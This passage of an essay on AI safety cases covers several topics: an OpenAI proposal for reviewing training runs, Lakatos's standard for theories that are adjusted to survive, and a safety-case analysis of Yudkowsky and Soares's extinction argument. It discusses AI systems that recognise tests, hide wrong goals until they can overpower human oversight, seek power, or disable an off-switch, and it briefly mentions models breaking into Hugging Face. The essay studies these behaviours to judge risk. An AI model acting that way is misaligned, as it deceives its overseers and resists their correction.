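A developer could make the total look better by writing the five assumptions as one and giving it 95%, so the length of the list is a poor guide to the strength of a case. It is better to remove the need for an assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. The argument that the core lacks enough of the right material is much stronger than a calculation that a core with enough material would be very unlikely to explode.

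Bloomfield and Rushby call the available methods for assigning a probability to a whole case "fairly weak" and think such figures are mainly useful for matching effort to risk. The 75% figure is a good reason to distrust a case that sounds almost certain, but it is only as reliable as the five 95% estimates used to calculate it.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On September 28, 2026, two months after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because complex new behaviour appears at each level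 of capability.

The documentation would cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the developer contains the model and how people monitor it. 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case would look for gaps in it, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent report. The training team would have to reply. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would each have a veto. The developer would also need a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

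The dissent report is an organised search for defeaters, and the pausing plan means an important new defeater should lead to action. However, the reviewers with a veto work for the company whose model they are reviewing. The monitoring requirement also focuses on known kinds of misbehaviour, so it protects less against new kinds.

OpenAI also limited the proposal's scope. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Readers can therefore see that a release needs another argument. In November OpenAI said its new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing its model releases. If so, the requirements affect decisions as well as paperwork.

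### What Lakatos asked of a theory under pressure

Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued that scientists do not usually abandon a theory when an observation contradicts it. They keep a *hard core* of central claims and adjust the surrounding assumptions, which he called the *protective belt*. He thought this was sometimes acceptable.

Astronomers in the 19th century found that Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, so astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

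Both adjustments protected the same core, but only the one about Uranus led to a discovery. Lakatos called a series of theories *progressive* if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be right. He called it *degenerating* if its supporters keep adjusting it only to fit facts that others have already found.

The same standard applies to someone who expects AI systems to scheme. If a model behaves well in a test, they can reply that it recognised the test. This could be reasonable if they also predict that the model will behave worse when it has less reason to suspect a test, and someone checks that prediction. If they give the same reply after every good result and predict nothing, their position is degenerating.

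Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* also shows how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. Mathematicians once believed that for every solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2, as it is for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). But a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

One response is to declare that a picture frame is not a proper solid. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*, and it keeps the rule but doesn't explain why the rule failed. Another response is to find the step in the proof that fails for a frame. The usual proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which the frame's hole makes impossible. Mathematicians can then add a condition that excludes frames for that reason, and use it to judge solids they have not yet examined.

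### When a simplification is true enough

Some admissions concern statements that everyone already knows are false. Physicists calculate with frictionless surfaces and ideal gases, neither of which exists. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications *felicitous falsehoods* and argues in *True Enough* (2017) that they can help people understand the world.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies her idea to safety cases. It distinguishes a felicitous falsehood from a useful assumption, which people adopt to reason about something and which may turn out to be true. A felicitous falsehood is deliberately inaccurate, because leaving out some detail makes an important structure or mechanism easier to see.

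Whether a simplification is true enough depends on what people use it for. A street map treats the Earth as flat, which is fine for crossing a town but would mislead a pilot flying from London to Tokyo. Barrett and colleagues point out that engineers working with a well-understood system know roughly how large the error is and when the simplification stops working. The off-switch game makes a simplification of this kind when it assumes a perfectly rational human, because a short calculation shows how many mistakes the human can make before the robot should stop deferring to her.

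### A safety case for "everyone dies"

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with current techniques would kill everyone. They restated the argument as a claim that building such a system would cause a catastrophe for civilisation, and divided it into four subclaims:

- Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
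- The resulting system would not share the aim of human survival.
- It would overpower human oversight.
- People would get no second chance after the first lethal failure, and no usable warning before it.

The argument needs all four subclaims to be true. Someone who thought each was 90% likely could be sure only that the conclusion was at least 60% likely. If the subclaims were independent, the conclusion would be about 66% likely.

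Yudkowsky and Soares also propose an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues point out that this proposal requires two further claims: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that countries must adopt it now. They find that the book argues for these claims much less fully.

They also suggest that the argument could serve as a defeater in someone else's safety case. It would then need much less support. If a developer claims the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, even a 5% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right would defeat the claim. A government could therefore reject the developer's safety case without believing that everyone will die.

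Barrett and colleagues then judged four of the argument's simplifications.

| Simplification | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Capability grows with computing power and data. | True enough for the past, but the trend may end before superintelligence, which is a possible defeater. |
| Nobody can inspect or list all the goals of a system trained with current techniques. | True enough, but high confidence about future systems probably requires more theoretical work. |
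| Systems trained by reinforcement learning have the goal of seeking power. | True enough, on theoretical and experimental grounds. |
| A powerful system with the wrong goals hides them until it is confident of overpowering people. | True enough, because present systems have some awareness of their situation and a system with the wrong goals would gain by hiding them. |

The verdict on power-seeking seems generous. Barrett and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning rewards success, so systems learn to seek power as a means to it. Neither Turner and colleagues' theorem nor Gallow's analysis supports so strong a claim. The simplification may be true enough for a developer choosing precautions, who loses little if it is wrong, but not to predict extinction.

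The simplification about hidden goals has a different drawback. It is sensible advice for designing a test, but anyone who also uses it to dismiss every good test result rules out most of the observations that could count against the argument.

Barrett and colleagues suspect that dismissing all the significant defeaters to the argument would be hard, so they doubt that anyone could complete the part of the safety case that deals with remaining doubt and overall confidence. They sketched the case rather than fully assessing it with probabilities.

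They also had no time to write the *Personal Understanding Statement* that their method requires. In it, the decision-maker shows that they can explain the case, reason about it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. They also record what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. For the treaty, the decision-maker would be a head of government, who would have to rely heavily on experts. Barrett and colleagues note that such trust is harder to justify when nobody has experience with superintelligent systems.

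Barrett and colleagues explain these difficulties by sorting systems into four groups. The first two contain existing systems, which people can test either thoroughly or only in part. The third contains systems that do not exist yet but resemble earlier ones, as most new aircraft do. The fourth, which includes superintelligence, contains systems with no predecessors and no mature theory. Reviewers can judge the quality of the reasoning about these systems but cannot check it against experience. For this group, Barrett and colleagues recommend making decisions in gradual steps that increase understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that gradual steps help only if people survive the first serious mistake, and their fourth subclaim is that people would not.

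The method had a clearer effect in a second trial, about a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI agent to write code. The team began with a real safety case from Google DeepMind, found defeaters it could not resolve, and limited the agent to one department. It then decided to invest in better controls and gather evidence instead of deploying the agent. This is encouraging, but the trial lasted only 12 weeks, nobody took the tests of understanding the team had written, and Bloomfield helped develop both the method and Assurance 2.0.

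### A test for honest limits

A safety case can look consistent because it leaves out whatever did not fit. Barrett and colleagues suggest checking whether the conclusion fails to account for a doubt stated elsewhere in the case, and whether the case is consistent only because the definition of the system was narrowed.

These questions and Lakatos's standard suggest that an admission is honest if it lowers people's stated confidence in the conclusion, changes a decision, or names an observation that would count against the core claim. If it does none of these, it only protects the theory from criticism. This test applies only to limits that matter, since a decision may not depend on every gap in someone's knowledge. People can also cheat, for example by lowering their confidence from 99% to 98.9%, so the change must be proportionate to the doubt.

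The core claim of the off-switch theorem, as a guide to design, is that uncertainty about human wishes makes machines accept correction. A supporter could restate this as "a machine will defer if it is uncertain in the right way". This restatement fails the test because, whenever a machine disabled its switch, the supporter could always say that its uncertainty was the wrong kind.

A better one would list what has to be true of a real machine:

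- It chooses the action with the highest expected value.
- Its hypotheses include whatever might make the action harmful.
- It has a roughly correct estimate of how often people make mistakes.
- It can tell people what they need to know to make the decision.
- It gains more from asking than it loses, and cannot get the same information more cheaply elsewhere.

A developer who was 95% confident in each of these could only be sure that the argument had at least a 75% chance of applying. 95% confidence in the second would be optimistic for a system that works in an open environment. The developer should then add a shutdown mechanism that works regardless of what the machine believes.

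The restatement also suggests an experiment. Researchers could repeat Benavoli and colleagues' comparison with real assistants instead of simulated robots, and see whether assistants that track their uncertainty defer more often when an action might be harmful than those that do not. If they did not defer more often, the theorem would still be true, but its usefulness as a guide to building assistants would be in doubt.

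The safety proof for the self-driving car assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 3 metres per second. Suppose the car hits someone riding an electric scooter. The developers could say that the rider was not a pedestrian, so the proof was still correct. That would be monster-barring, and it would change neither the car nor its stated level of safety.

The developers could instead state how often the assumption fails. If one person in 1,000 near the road moves faster than the limit, and the car passes 20 people on a trip, about 2% of trips will include someone the proof does not cover. The developers would have to report this figure with the proof and make the car slow down when its sensors detect a faster person. They could also say in advance that they will stop using the proof as evidence of safety on any route where the monitor finds more than, say, two such people in 1,000. This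 passes the test in all three ways, although it still depends on the sensors noticing the scooter.

### When the core claim should fall

A correct theorem stays true, but people should stop relying on it for a safety decision as soon as their confidence falls below what the decision requires. The company needed about 94% confidence for full access, so a defeater that reduced its confidence to 87.5% would be enough reason to stop relying on the theorem, even if nobody had a better theory of how the agent works.

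Lakatos thought that a degenerating theory could recover and that scientists could reasonably keep working on it if they were open about its record. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, no one would ever have to give up a theory under this standard. Supporters of a safety theory can partly answer him by writing down, before they see the results, which observations would make them abandon the core claim. If they repeatedly explain away those observations without predicting anything new, and a rival theory predicts the results better, they should drop the claim.

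For Yudkowsky and Soares, the most useful evidence would concern the subclaim that a superintelligent system would not share the aim of human survival. Researchers could train some models to have hidden goals and check whether testers could find those goals without being told which models had them. If the testers reliably succeeded, and the same methods kept finding no hidden goals in ordinary models as these became more capable, this subclaim would become much less likely. The argument needs all four subclaims, so its conclusion would become less likely too. Yudkowsky and Soares could still object that a superintelligent system might defeat tests that worked on weaker ones, but they would then need to say what evidence short of a catastrophe could change their minds.

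Some precautions based on the claim that everyone would die could be justified even if the claim itself could no longer be defended. A government that gave the argument a 5% chance of being right would have no reason to predict extinction, but it would still have a strong reason to refuse a developer who could not show why the argument was wrong.
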